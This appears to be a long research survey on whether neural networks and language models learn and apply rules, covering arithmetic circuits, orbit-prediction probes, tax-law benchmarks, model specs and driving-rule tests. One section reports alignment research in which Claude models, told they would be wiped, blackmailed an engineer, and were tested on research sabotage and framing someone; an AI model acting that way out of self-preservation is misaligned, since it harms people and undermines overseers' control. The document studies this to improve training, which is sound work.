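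Researchers still disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions and describes a rival account in which models add by a clock-like method similar to the one in the grokking experiments. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified explanation as an open problem. Nikankin's and Naganna's teams also required the models to answer immediately, without writing out their working. A model that writes out its working can add column by column, even if its units use a different method for immediate answers.

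### Good predictions without the law

A network can also predict almost perfectly without having found the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems. The simulation followed Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

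F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

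They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had apparently kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict legal moves.

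In another test, they gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. A network that organised games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, and an identical one with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71, so the earlier training to predict moves had not helped.

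A network that predicts only whether car A will wait could treat a red light and a car on the right as the same situation, since A waits in both. Its predictions would be accurate until the reason for waiting mattered, such as when a traffic light is broken.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to how Vafa's team had set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, gave their network coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the training data to keep errors from building up.

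What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, its activity closely tracked the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. With only two, it tracked the gravitational force almost exactly. Liu and colleagues used probes rather than interventions, so they showed that the network contained this information but not that it used it.

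The network with 100 positions had found Kepler's rule, which also fits every orbit in the data, and it predicted more accurately than the network that tracked forces, as Newton's rule does. The two rules would give different predictions only on a new task, such as a planet that passes close to a second star. Similarly, "yield to the right" and "yield to whoever arrives first" give the same answer if the car on the right always arrives first. More of the same data would not favour Newton's rule over Kepler's, but a change to the network's design did.

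### From three words to rules with exceptions

The experiments on ABA and ABB show that ordinary training can give a network internal roles that different things can fill, and that those roles can determine its answer. A network needs at least this to follow the right-before-left rule.

Right of way also involves things these patterns leave out. The role in ABA depends on whether two words are the same, and the network can read both words directly, whereas "on the right of" depends on whose right is meant. Every problem also contains an example of its own rule, but a driver has learned the rule before reaching a crossing. Most importantly, a right-of-way rule can be overridden, which never happens with ABA.

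Networks can do more than one step of this kind of reasoning internally. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes "deduction heads", found by Brinkmann and colleagues, which move information up a tree one level at a time through successive layers. A chain such as "C waits for D, so B can't go yet" could use a similar mechanism, but an exception also has to cancel a conclusion that would otherwise follow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) finds evidence of internal mechanisms for only a handful of the many abilities that researchers have attributed to language models.

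Most of the evidence on how models handle exceptions comes from their outputs. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), several leading models did well on inferences from statements such as "birds fly", which are generally true despite exceptions such as penguins. But most models either failed to distinguish these inferences from strict logical ones or treated the statements as if they had no exceptions. *ABD* (2026) asked eleven models to supply exceptions that would reconcile a general rule with a set of facts. The stronger models usually found exceptions that worked, so the test also scored how few cases they exempted. Neither study shows whether a model represents a rule and its exception separately or has learned the answers for each combination.

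Li and Webb's results suggest that networks may have trouble with exceptions in traffic data. Their networks were slow to develop roles when particular words always filled particular roles, and many exceptions on the road look distinctive. For instance, an ambulance with its siren on always has priority, so a network can learn to give way to ambulances without any general notion of one rule overriding another. That would work for ambulances but not for an exception that looks different each time.

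Causal interventions could test this directly. If B is on A's right and D is on A's left, swapping their role patterns should make A wait for D instead of B. If a police officer then waves A through, the same swap should make no difference, because A may go whoever is on the right. Removing only the activity that represents the officer's signal should make A wait again. A network that passed all three tests would have both the rule and the exception, and would give the exception priority.

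## How language models apply statutes and written principles

A language model has usually read the rules in words, unlike the small networks trained on word patterns or benefit claims. This makes it important to distinguish the abilities to state a rule, to apply it to a described case, and to be governed by it. The conduct test checks the last of these.

Early large models were poor even at stating rules. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) asked the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to recite 530 sections of the United States Code, the collected federal statutes, from their numbers alone. GPT-3 always produced something that sounded like a statute, but never the exact text. They then ranked all the sections in the same title of the Code by how closely they matched each recitation. On average, the correct section came 48% of the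 way down the list, close to the 50% expected if GPT-3 had ignored the section number.

Newer models probably recite statutes much better. A tester can also put the statute in the prompt, so that the model only has to apply it.

### A divorce and two tax years

Statutory reasoning means applying the text of a law to the facts of a case. Researchers who study it in tax law mostly use SARA, a dataset introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). SARA is built from nine simplified sections of the US tax code and has 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the task is to decide whether a claim follows from the facts and the statute, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. For each subsection, Holzenberger and colleagues wrote one case where it applies and one where it doesn't.

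Section 7703(a)(2) provides that a person legally separated from a spouse under a decree of divorce does not count as married. In one case, Alice and Bob marry in April 2012 and separate under a decree of divorce in September 2017. Does section 7703(a)(2) apply to Alice for 2012?

To answer, a reader first has to match the facts to the roles in the rule, with Alice as the individual, Bob as the spouse, and the 2017 decree as the decree. The reader then has to notice that this decree did not exist in 2012, so the answer is no. For 2018 it would be yes. A model that output "yes" whenever a case mentioned a divorce would be right about 2018 but wrong about 2012.

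The subsection is an exception to a general rule about who is married, and other rules depend on whether a person is married. For example, one clause of section 63, on deductions, replaces $600 with $750 for anyone who is neither married nor a surviving spouse, so the decree can also change Alice's deduction. Fifty of SARA's provisions contain an exception or a substitution of this kind.

The tax cases add arithmetic. In another SARA case, Alice is a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407 in 2017. Section 1(b) sets her tax at $17,544 plus 31% of her income above $76,400:

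17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the resulting program answered every case correctly. All the questions therefore have definite answers, which is unusual in law.

### Statutes made of invented words

GPT-3 got 71 of SARA's 100 yes-or-no test cases right when the prompt included the statute. Guessing would give 50, and with the same prompt minus the statute GPT-3 got 38. But GPT-3 had also met the tax code in training. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues showed it the text of SARA's nine sections, it correctly named eight of them. To separate reasoning from memory, they wrote a program that generates statutes out of nonsense words. One of them defines its terms like this:

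- 1001(a): a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- 1001(b): a "soultratessly" is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- 1001(c): a "parkinse" is any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 had to decide whether section 1001(b) of an invented statute applied to Alexis, a "portle". It doesn't apply to her, because a portle is a "parkinse" and section 1001(c) covers those. GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost perfectly but still concluded that section 1001(b) applied.

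GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on statutes of this size, but that figure overstates its ability, because nearly all its errors were saying that a provision applied when it did not. The right answer was no for half of the questions, and GPT-3 got only about half of those right. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 77% when the researchers asked whether section 1001(b) applied to Alexis, but 54% when they asked whether it applied to her, "making her a rolang". Alexis is a rolang, but under section 1001(c), and this true statement probably pushed GPT-3 towards answering yes.

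GPT-3 did equally badly when the definitions were written as numbered sentences, so the legal format did not cause the poor performance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 100% on statutes of this size, but only to 81% on statutes with three levels of definitions and three alternatives in each. None of these statutes contained an exception or the word "not".

### Changing the numbers in the tax code

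Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested several models on SARA's 100 tax cases, which the GPT-3 study had left out as too hard. The researchers gave the models all of SARA's statutes and asked for the exact tax in each case. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, got 48 right. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 56 and 74, and GPT-5 got 76. Many of GPT-5's mistakes seem to have been slips. When the researchers accepted an answer only if two separate attempts agreed, GPT-5 answered 82 cases and got 73 of them right.

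By then SARA had been online for five years, so models could have learned the cases themselves. A flaw in LegalBench, a popular collection of legal tests that includes SARA, shows how this could distort a score. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that LegalBench's version of the $24,056 case leaves out the tax rates, but the expected answer still confirms the amount. A model can give that answer only by remembering the rates or by guessing.

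In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorised SARA cases by asking them to pick a case's original wording from among reworded versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4.1 at least 31%. These scores suggest memorisation, but another language model wrote the reworded versions, and a capable model might recognise that model's style.

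Their second test is more informative. They changed numbers and dates in the statutes, left the cases alone, and recalculated the answers, so a model that reproduced memorized amounts would be wrong wherever the change affected the tax. In another version, they also changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models. The yes-or-no questions are the ones that involve numbers.

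| Model | Tax owed: original | Tax owed: new law | Tax owed: new law and cases | Yes or no: original | Yes or no: new law | Yes or no: new law and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 49 | 32 | 80 | 81 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 66 | 54 | 98 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 | 74 | 98 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 77 | 66 | 97 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 75 | 73 | 99 | 84 | 75 |

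Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorisation had substantially inflated the original scores. Two oddities in the yes-or-no scores make them weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Under the new law, all twelve models scored between 80% and 85%, although their original scores had ranged from 80% to 99%. With both changes, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5 by 11 points, even though it calculated the right tax less than half as often. Some of the new questions may be listed with wrong answers, or share a feature that causes strong models in particular to fail.

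The tax columns are easier to trust, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact dollar amount. The four stronger models lost only three to six points there when the law was changed, so in most cases they must have been applying the numbers in the prompt rather than ones they remembered. When the cases were changed as well, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 lost 16 points in total, so familiarity probably helped them somewhat. None of the changes altered the structure of the rules, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a tax code with a new exception, or a country that gave priority to traffic from the left.

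In the same study, a language model translated only the facts of each case into Prolog, and a logic program then applied hand-written versions of the statutes. GPT-4o's score on the tax cases rose from 10% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81% to 88%. On questions without numbers, such as who counts as a dependent, most models did better when they answered directly. When Jurayj and colleagues had models translate the statutes too, o3's score rose from 56 to 75, but GPT-5's fell from 76 to 53, mostly because 34 of its programs failed to run or to finish in time.

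### Harder cases and missing rules

Models apply rules more unevenly than average scores show. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration, with a difficult subset for each area. On 35 difficult SARA tax cases, no model got more than 44.4% right, and GPT-5.1 got 15.9% when it answered directly. Questions chosen for their difficulty are bound to produce low scores. On the difficult baggage fee questions, however, o3 scored 18.5% when it had to write a logic program without examples and 90.8% when the prompt contained worked examples. The statute was in the prompt both times, so the models seem to have lacked a method for using it. GPT-3 had benefited from examples in the same way three years earlier.

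Language models are also less accurate when a case includes irrelevant facts or requires a long chain of reasoning. *OpenExempt* (2026) generates questions from the US Bankruptcy Code and can vary one source of difficulty at a time. The accuracy of the 13 models tested fell sharply rather than steadily once the reasoning became long or the case included statements that obscured the relevant facts.

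*RuleWeaver* (2026) tests whether models can find the relevant rules in a large set and apply them to a scenario. The finding most relevant to right of way is that models scored consistently low on rules that depended on an exception. They did better where they only had to match a condition to the facts. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the main comparison, 53.8. Kimi-K2.6 was the best at finding rules and cited about 73% of those it needed.

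This fits the experiments with small networks, which learned a rule's conditions worst when those conditions seldom decided the outcome. But the explanation has to be different, because a language model with the exception in its prompt doesn't need examples to learn it. It has to recognise that the exception is relevant. The phrase "the car comes from the right" gives no cue to check whether that car is leaving a field track, so a model that stops at the first rule that fits will miss the exception.

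Lawyers usually have to find the relevant provisions themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several models took the exam for membership of the Polish National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The examiners praised the models' style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. Some models cited statutes that don't exist, and others cited real provisions that had nothing to do with their arguments. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results are a reason not to grade legal reasoning by its fluency.

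### Where the wording runs out

Researchers can score answers on tests such as SARA as right or wrong because the designers removed the vagueness. Blair-Stanek and colleagues contrast SARA's cases with *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs statute. Careful attention to definitions would not settle that question, or whether roller skates are vehicles under Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park.

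Santosh and colleagues describe how researchers in artificial intelligence and law dealt with such terms before language models. When a 1987 program reached a question that its rules couldn't settle, it followed both possible answers. A later program, HYPO, generated arguments about trade secret cases in three steps. One side cites the precedent that shares the most relevant facts with the new case. The other side points out a difference and cites a precedent that went the opposite way. The first side then explains why that precedent is also different from the new case. HYPO produced an argument for each side, so nobody could score its output against a single correct answer.

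Researchers can still compare models' answers with officials' actual decisions. The immigration questions in Dou and colleagues' collection come from 242 real appeals, half of them successful, in which the deciding office had to weigh several legal criteria together. The researchers gave the models the law and a summary of the facts, but not the office's reasoning. On 28 difficult appeals, GPT-5.1 achieved the highest macro-F1 score, 71.5, when answering directly. Most other results were near or below the roughly 50 expected from guessing. With so few cases, the margin of error on GPT-5.1's score is about 16 points either way.

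This is weak evidence. A low score may occur because the model misjudged the criteria or because the office decided a borderline case in one of two defensible ways. The word "materially" in section 8 of the road code creates a similar ambiguity.

### Principles for the model's own conduct

In all of these tests the law applies to someone else, such as Alice, who owes the tax that the model calculates. But AI companies also write principles for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out how the company wanted its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, which models should not pursue autonomously. Models were instead to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people might disagree with the result.

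The German road code ranks its signals and signs in a similar way. OpenAI also gave purposes a role. The Spec's preamble describes what the company is trying to achieve, and it was meant to help when it was unclear how the Spec applied. Fuller had made much the same point about purpose when he discussed the army truck in the park.

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a document it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated how to make models act on it, starting from a failure in a fictional test. In the test, Claude works as an agent that reads and sends a company's email. It learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In a typical case, the model wrote that using the information "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey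 area and went ahead. The model had stated the norm and correctly applied it to its own plan, but did not follow it.

The researchers think the cause was a gap in training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, and what it learned there did not reliably carry over to situations in which it could send emails. A car that learned traffic law from text and steering from recordings might have the same gap, and probably a wider one, since sending an email still involves writing.

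### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept only the responses in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on them. They then improved the responses by adding instructions to think about ethics and established norms when generating them, and removed these instructions before training. The AI's decisions in the examples stayed the same, but it now explained them.

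In a third version, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave advice. For instance, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
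|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, AI also gives its reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row most closely resembles imitation learning from flawless drivers. Every example showed the right decision in a situation much like the test, yet about two thirds of the misbehaviour remained. Adding reasons removed most of that remaining misbehaviour. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because the pattern was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples.

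However, a low score on the test can mislead. As in the benefit experiments, a developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have picked the wrong network. Training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no improvement on a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had not included them.

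Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training, so advice alone was not what helped. The written principle had its effect before training began, by shaping the examples. Developers use the road code in a similar way when they delete recordings of drivers rolling through stop signs, but they pass on only the code's judgments about what is allowed, without the reasons.

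The researchers also trained a model more directly on the principles. Before its conversational training, they trained it on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, all written by language models. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories dealt with blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

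A model could learn to recite the constitution from such documents without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues report that the models that recalled its content best also tended to do better on the blackmail test. However, this is weaker evidence that the models acted on what they recalled than it seems, because they had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and conduct separately.

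Two other observations suggest that the model had not fully adopted the principles as its own. After the training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. And in a sabotage test on Claude Sonnet 4 before this extra training, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. The researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between its general training and its training in reasoning. The documents about bad behaviour made the model do worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, with conversations and agent tasks, the kind of document made no substantial difference.

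The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and the reasons for its conduct, and Anthropic then further trained a model that was meant to play that character. If this link between the documents and the model explains the different results, training on general documents about good behaviour would do little, and a model would need to learn that the principles are about itself. Training the same model on each set of documents would test this fairly directly.

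## Recognising signs and deciding who must yield

In the tax cases, the facts are given in words, and Alice is already named as the person who owes the tax. But to apply right-before-left at a crossing, a driver has to see the other vehicles, work out where each one is coming from and decide which role each one fills. Vision-language models can attempt all of this. Since 2025, several teams have tested them on road scenes, and some of the tests include questions about both signs and priority.

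### A driving theory test for models

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built DriveQA, a set of questions modelled on the written test that American learner drivers take. For the text part, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 multiple-choice questions from the driver's handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and people checked them. For the picture part, Wei and colleagues added 220 kinds of American traffic sign to CARLA, a driving simulator. They also placed cars of different colours at simulated junctions and took pictures from a driver's position and from above.

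Wei and colleagues print one right-of-way question in which a yellow, a red and a blue car arrive at the same moment at a junction without signs or lights. The yellow car will turn left and the other two will go straight. The options for who has the right of way are the three cars and "no one needs to yield". The answer is the blue car, because it is on the red car's right and a car going straight has priority over one turning left. The text gives each car's manoeuvre, but only the picture shows where the cars are.

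The table gives percentages of correct answers from 2025. Every question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

| Picture questions | GPT-4o | Mini-InternVL (2 billion weights) | Mini-InternVL after training on DriveQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, four types | 94–95 | 45–66 | 91–97 |
| Priority at a T-junction, driver's view | 55.1 | 27.8 | 86.7 |
| Priority at a T-junction, from above | 60.4 | 24.8 | 82.1 |
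| Priority at a crossing, driver's view | 50.5 | 26.0 | 74.3 |
| Priority at a crossing, from above | 59.1 | 25.7 | 76.0 |

GPT-4o scored 97% on text questions about right of way and lane choice when the prompt included relevant handbook passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

GPT-4o would get about 91% (0.94 × 0.97) of the priority questions right if they required only recognising the cars as reliably as it recognises signs and applying the rule as reliably as it does in text. It actually scored 51% to 60%. The most likely reason for the shortfall is a failure of variable binding, which here meant working out which way each car was facing and then which car was on whose right. Cars hidden from view can explain only a small part of the shortfall, because the view from above raised the score by five points at T-junctions and nine at crossings. The split between recognising signs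 and deciding priority was starker in Mini-InternVL, which recognised many signs before the extra training but did no better than chance on priority.

Even 51% to 60% may overstate GPT-4o's ability. In the question about the three cars, anyone who knows that traffic going straight usually goes first can rule out the yellow car without looking at the picture. Assuming that the question contains a conflict also rules out "no one needs to yield". A guess between red and blue is then right half the time. If many of the questions are like this, GPT-4o may have got little information from the pictures.

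### How good the comparison is

The text and picture questions cover different scenes. GPT-4o wrote the text questions itself, using the same handbooks from which it later received passages as help. A question about the correct lane for a turn, for example, doesn't require sorting three cars into roles. The 97% therefore shows that GPT-4o could find and use a written rule, but not that it could have solved the three-car problem from a written description. A fairer test would give it the same junction twice, once as a picture and once as a text such as "the red car comes from the south and the blue car from the east".

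The sign questions were also easier than they look, because the wrong options were often unlike the right one. When Wei and colleagues drew the wrong options from the same category as the right sign, and gave numerical signs only numerical alternatives, GPT-4o's score fell from 94% to 79%. It scored 85% on 1,303 photographs of real streets. The gap between recognising a sign and deciding who goes first was therefore smaller than it appears from the headline figures, but it did not disappear.

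The last column of the table is the most relevant to whether networks can learn right of way at all. Mini-InternVL is tiny by current standards, yet after training on DriveQA it answered 74% to 87% of the priority questions correctly, far more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lower scores in 2025 therefore did not reflect a limit on neural networks in general. However, the test covered only ordinary cases and used new pictures from the same simulator as the training pictures, and the check on real street photographs covered only signs. The trained model also did worse at four-armed crossings than at T-junctions, as one would expect if extra cars made it harder to work out each car's role.

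### Rules in combination

The three-car question requires two rules, one about cars on the right and one about left turns. Ma, Zhang and colleagues focused on such combinations in *DriveCombo*, a test published in March 2026. They split the traffic codes of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia into single rules and labelled each as static or dynamic, and as requiring, forbidding or permitting an action. Static rules depend on signs, markings or other fixed conditions, while dynamic rules depend on other road users. The researchers then combined rules about the same action, discarded pairs that could not occur in the same place at the same time, and used language models and CARLA to turn the rest into scenes. The test has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions at five levels.

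The simplest example of a conflict is two speed rules that no single speed can satisfy. A motorway minimum of 110 km/h conflicts with a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog, so a foggy motorway belongs to level 5. A maximum of 70 km/h and a fog limit of 30 km/h belong to a lower level because any speed up to 30 km/h satisfies both.

Models normally received four pictures from each scene. In a second version, they received a written description instead and answered the same questions. DriveQA lacks this controlled comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5 pro and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with public weights. Guessing would again give 25%.

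| Level | Rules in the scene | GPT-5 pro, pictures | GPT-5 pro, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, pictures | Qwen3-VL-8B, pictures, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9 | 89.2 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| 2 | Static rules that agree | 83.7 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 89.8 |
| 3 | Dynamic rules that agree | 72.1 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| 4 | Static and dynamic rules that agree | 69.8 | 75.8 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 60.2 |

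Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to GPT-5 pro, at 44% and 43% on level 5. Giving these three models text instead of pictures raised their scores by two to seven points, depending on the level. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right.

The small gain from text seems to contradict DriveQA, where GPT-4o did much better without pictures. DriveCombo tested newer models, but its questions also differ. They are nearly always about what the driver of one particular car should do, and that car always fills the main role, as car A did when the camera was behind its windscreen. At DriveQA's junctions, any of the coloured cars could be the one that must yield. The two results are consistent if the models of 2025 had trouble with two separate tasks: sorting several cars into roles from a picture, and deciding what to do when more than one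 rule applies. Describing the scene in words helps with the first task but hardly at all with the second.

GPT-5 pro did worse when a scene contained more rules, even if the rules didn't conflict. Its score fell from 84% with two static rules to 61% with five. When rules conflicted, it fell from 44% to 35%.

All of these models date from 2025, and their successors probably do better, as later models did on the ConceptARC puzzles. The level 5 figures also need more caution than the others because of how Ma and colleagues decided what counts as a right answer.

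### A fallen cone at night

In one example that Ma and colleagues gave the question-writing model, roughly paraphrased, a car is driving at night and a traffic cone has fallen over in the road ahead. One rule forbids changing lanes at night, but the cone is a reason to change lanes. The driver can use a brief gap, stay in the lane, make a slight adjustment, or brake firmly and stop. According to the answer key, the driver should stay in the lane.

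The key follows from a ranking of nine considerations, from highest to lowest:

1. the safety of pedestrians
2. giving way to emergency vehicles
3. officers directing traffic
4. traffic lights
5. traffic signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between road users
8. defensive driving
9. emergency exceptions

The cone case involves no pedestrian, officer or signal. The ban on changing lanes at night presumably counts as defensive driving, and swerving round the cone as an emergency exception. Defensive driving ranks higher, so the car stays in its lane.

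The middle of this list agrees with the German road code. The emergency exception is oddly ranked last, which means every other rule would override it and it would never apply. The ranking is also based on two Chinese legal texts, although the questions come from five countries, and the models were not given the ranking. A model that put avoiding an obstacle above a general caution about darkness would be marked wrong, even though many driving instructors might agree with it.

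Ma and colleagues also made the level 5 questions vague on purpose. They told the question-writing model to place each scene in a borderline condition, so that the test-taker has to judge whether a rule applies, and to avoid making the safest action the right answer every time. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it misjudged the scene, judged an open-textured term differently, or ranked the rules differently, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

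The checks on the answer key are weaker than they appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and a question stayed in only if Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 pro all approved it. Each of these models then got more than half of the level 5 questions wrong. Approving the questions was easier than answering them because the models were shown the answer and an explanation. The instructions also contain an error in an example about an ambulance, where the listed answer is B, staying in lane at the same speed, but the explanation says that A, pulling over, is correct.

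However, human drivers scored above 98%, so the answer key can't be arbitrary. They probably had the test's ranking or something close to it in mind, since they agreed so well on deliberately borderline cases. A model can learn some of the same pattern from examples. Retrieved passages from the codes and step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 35% to 41% on conflicts, and training on DriveCombo questions took it to 60%. This evidence suggests that the models of 2025 did not share the test's ranking, but it doesn't establish that they could not resolve conflicts between rules. Putting the ranking in the prompt would show how much of the shortfall was due to not knowing it.

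### When the missing piece is the rule

In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (June 2026) ran an experiment of that kind with local traffic rules instead of a ranking. Their 5,053 multiple-choice questions use real road scenes from six countries, where similar scenes can call for different actions. For instance, turning right at a red light is usually legal in the United States and China but generally forbidden in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from number plates, signs and other clues.

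The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. InternVL3-8B got 61% of questions right when given only the scene and question, and 77% when the prompt also included the relevant rule. Its score rose most on questions about what Japanese scenes show, from 18% to 96%. Many of the errors on these questions concerned signs. A Japanese stop sign is a triangle pointing downwards, a shape that means "give way" in many other countries. The model apparently saw the triangle but applied the wrong rule to it. Even "stop sign", the standard example of a perceptual category in this debate, depends on a convention that can't be learned from the shape alone.

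However, the rule in the prompt may have revealed some of the answers. InternVL3-8B scored 65% with the rule but no picture, and 49% with neither. Many questions about what to do include a cautious option, such as slowing down or yielding, which is often correct. When the researchers supplied a rule that did not match the scene, accuracy dropped noticeably because the models tended to follow it anyway. A person who knows right-before-left checks that there is no priority sign before relying on it, but supplying a rule did not by itself teach the models to check whether it applied.

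A model can also learn to apply local traffic rules without having them in the prompt. Ma, Xiao and Jiang trained InternVL3-8B to reproduce, without seeing the relevant rule, the answers it gave when the rule was provided. After this training, it scored 77% when given only the scene and the question. Among the errors they examined on Japanese scenes, the share caused by missing knowledge of local rules fell from 84% before training to 34% afterwards. Misread images and faulty reasoning made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

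### Recognition without a decision

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six small open models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, yes-or-no questions about photographs of real roads. Guessing would get 50% right. At junctions, the models got 78% to 87% right on what was visible, such as the state of a traffic light, 52% to 71% on what the driver should do, and 34% to 81% on whether something was a hazard.

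As in DriveQA, models did better at recognition than at decisions, but part of the gap may come from the labels. A program derived these from existing notes on each photograph. It could look up the answer to "is there a pedestrian?", but for "should the driver slow down?" it had to combine several notes using a fixed formula. A model's answer can differ from the formula's and still be right.

Some errors are harder to excuse. Moondream, the weakest model at junctions, was right 85% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 46% when it was no, so it answered yes more often than not in both cases. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear-weather photographs, between 13% and 39% of answers changed, depending on the model. Not every answer should change with the weather, but a model that changes only 13% of them probably makes little use of it.

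The models had the most trouble with negation. In the questions about weather, they mostly kept their answers when Gangisetty and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning. But when the researchers added a "not", five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73%, so a model of this size can do better. Negation matters for right of way because right-before-left has two negative conditions: no sign governs the pair, and no exception applies. Even if a model perceives the scene accurately, it can't apply the rule reliably if it treats "not governed by a sign" much like "governed by a sign".

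### Asking people instead

The correct answers are known for simulated junctions because a program placed the cars. Real traffic is messier, and *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, June 2026) studied it without a set of correct answers. Ten drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten vision-language models watched 20 five-second dashcam clips from the two cities and answered 20 questions about each, including which vehicle had the right of way. The researchers had picked clips on which models disagreed most.

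Drivers from the two cities gave similar answers wherever the clip came from, but the models' answers differed from the drivers'. The size of this difference is uncertain because a language model scored the agreement between answers, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average agreement between drivers and models was 0.22, but it was almost exactly zero when the two models from the same family as the judge were excluded.

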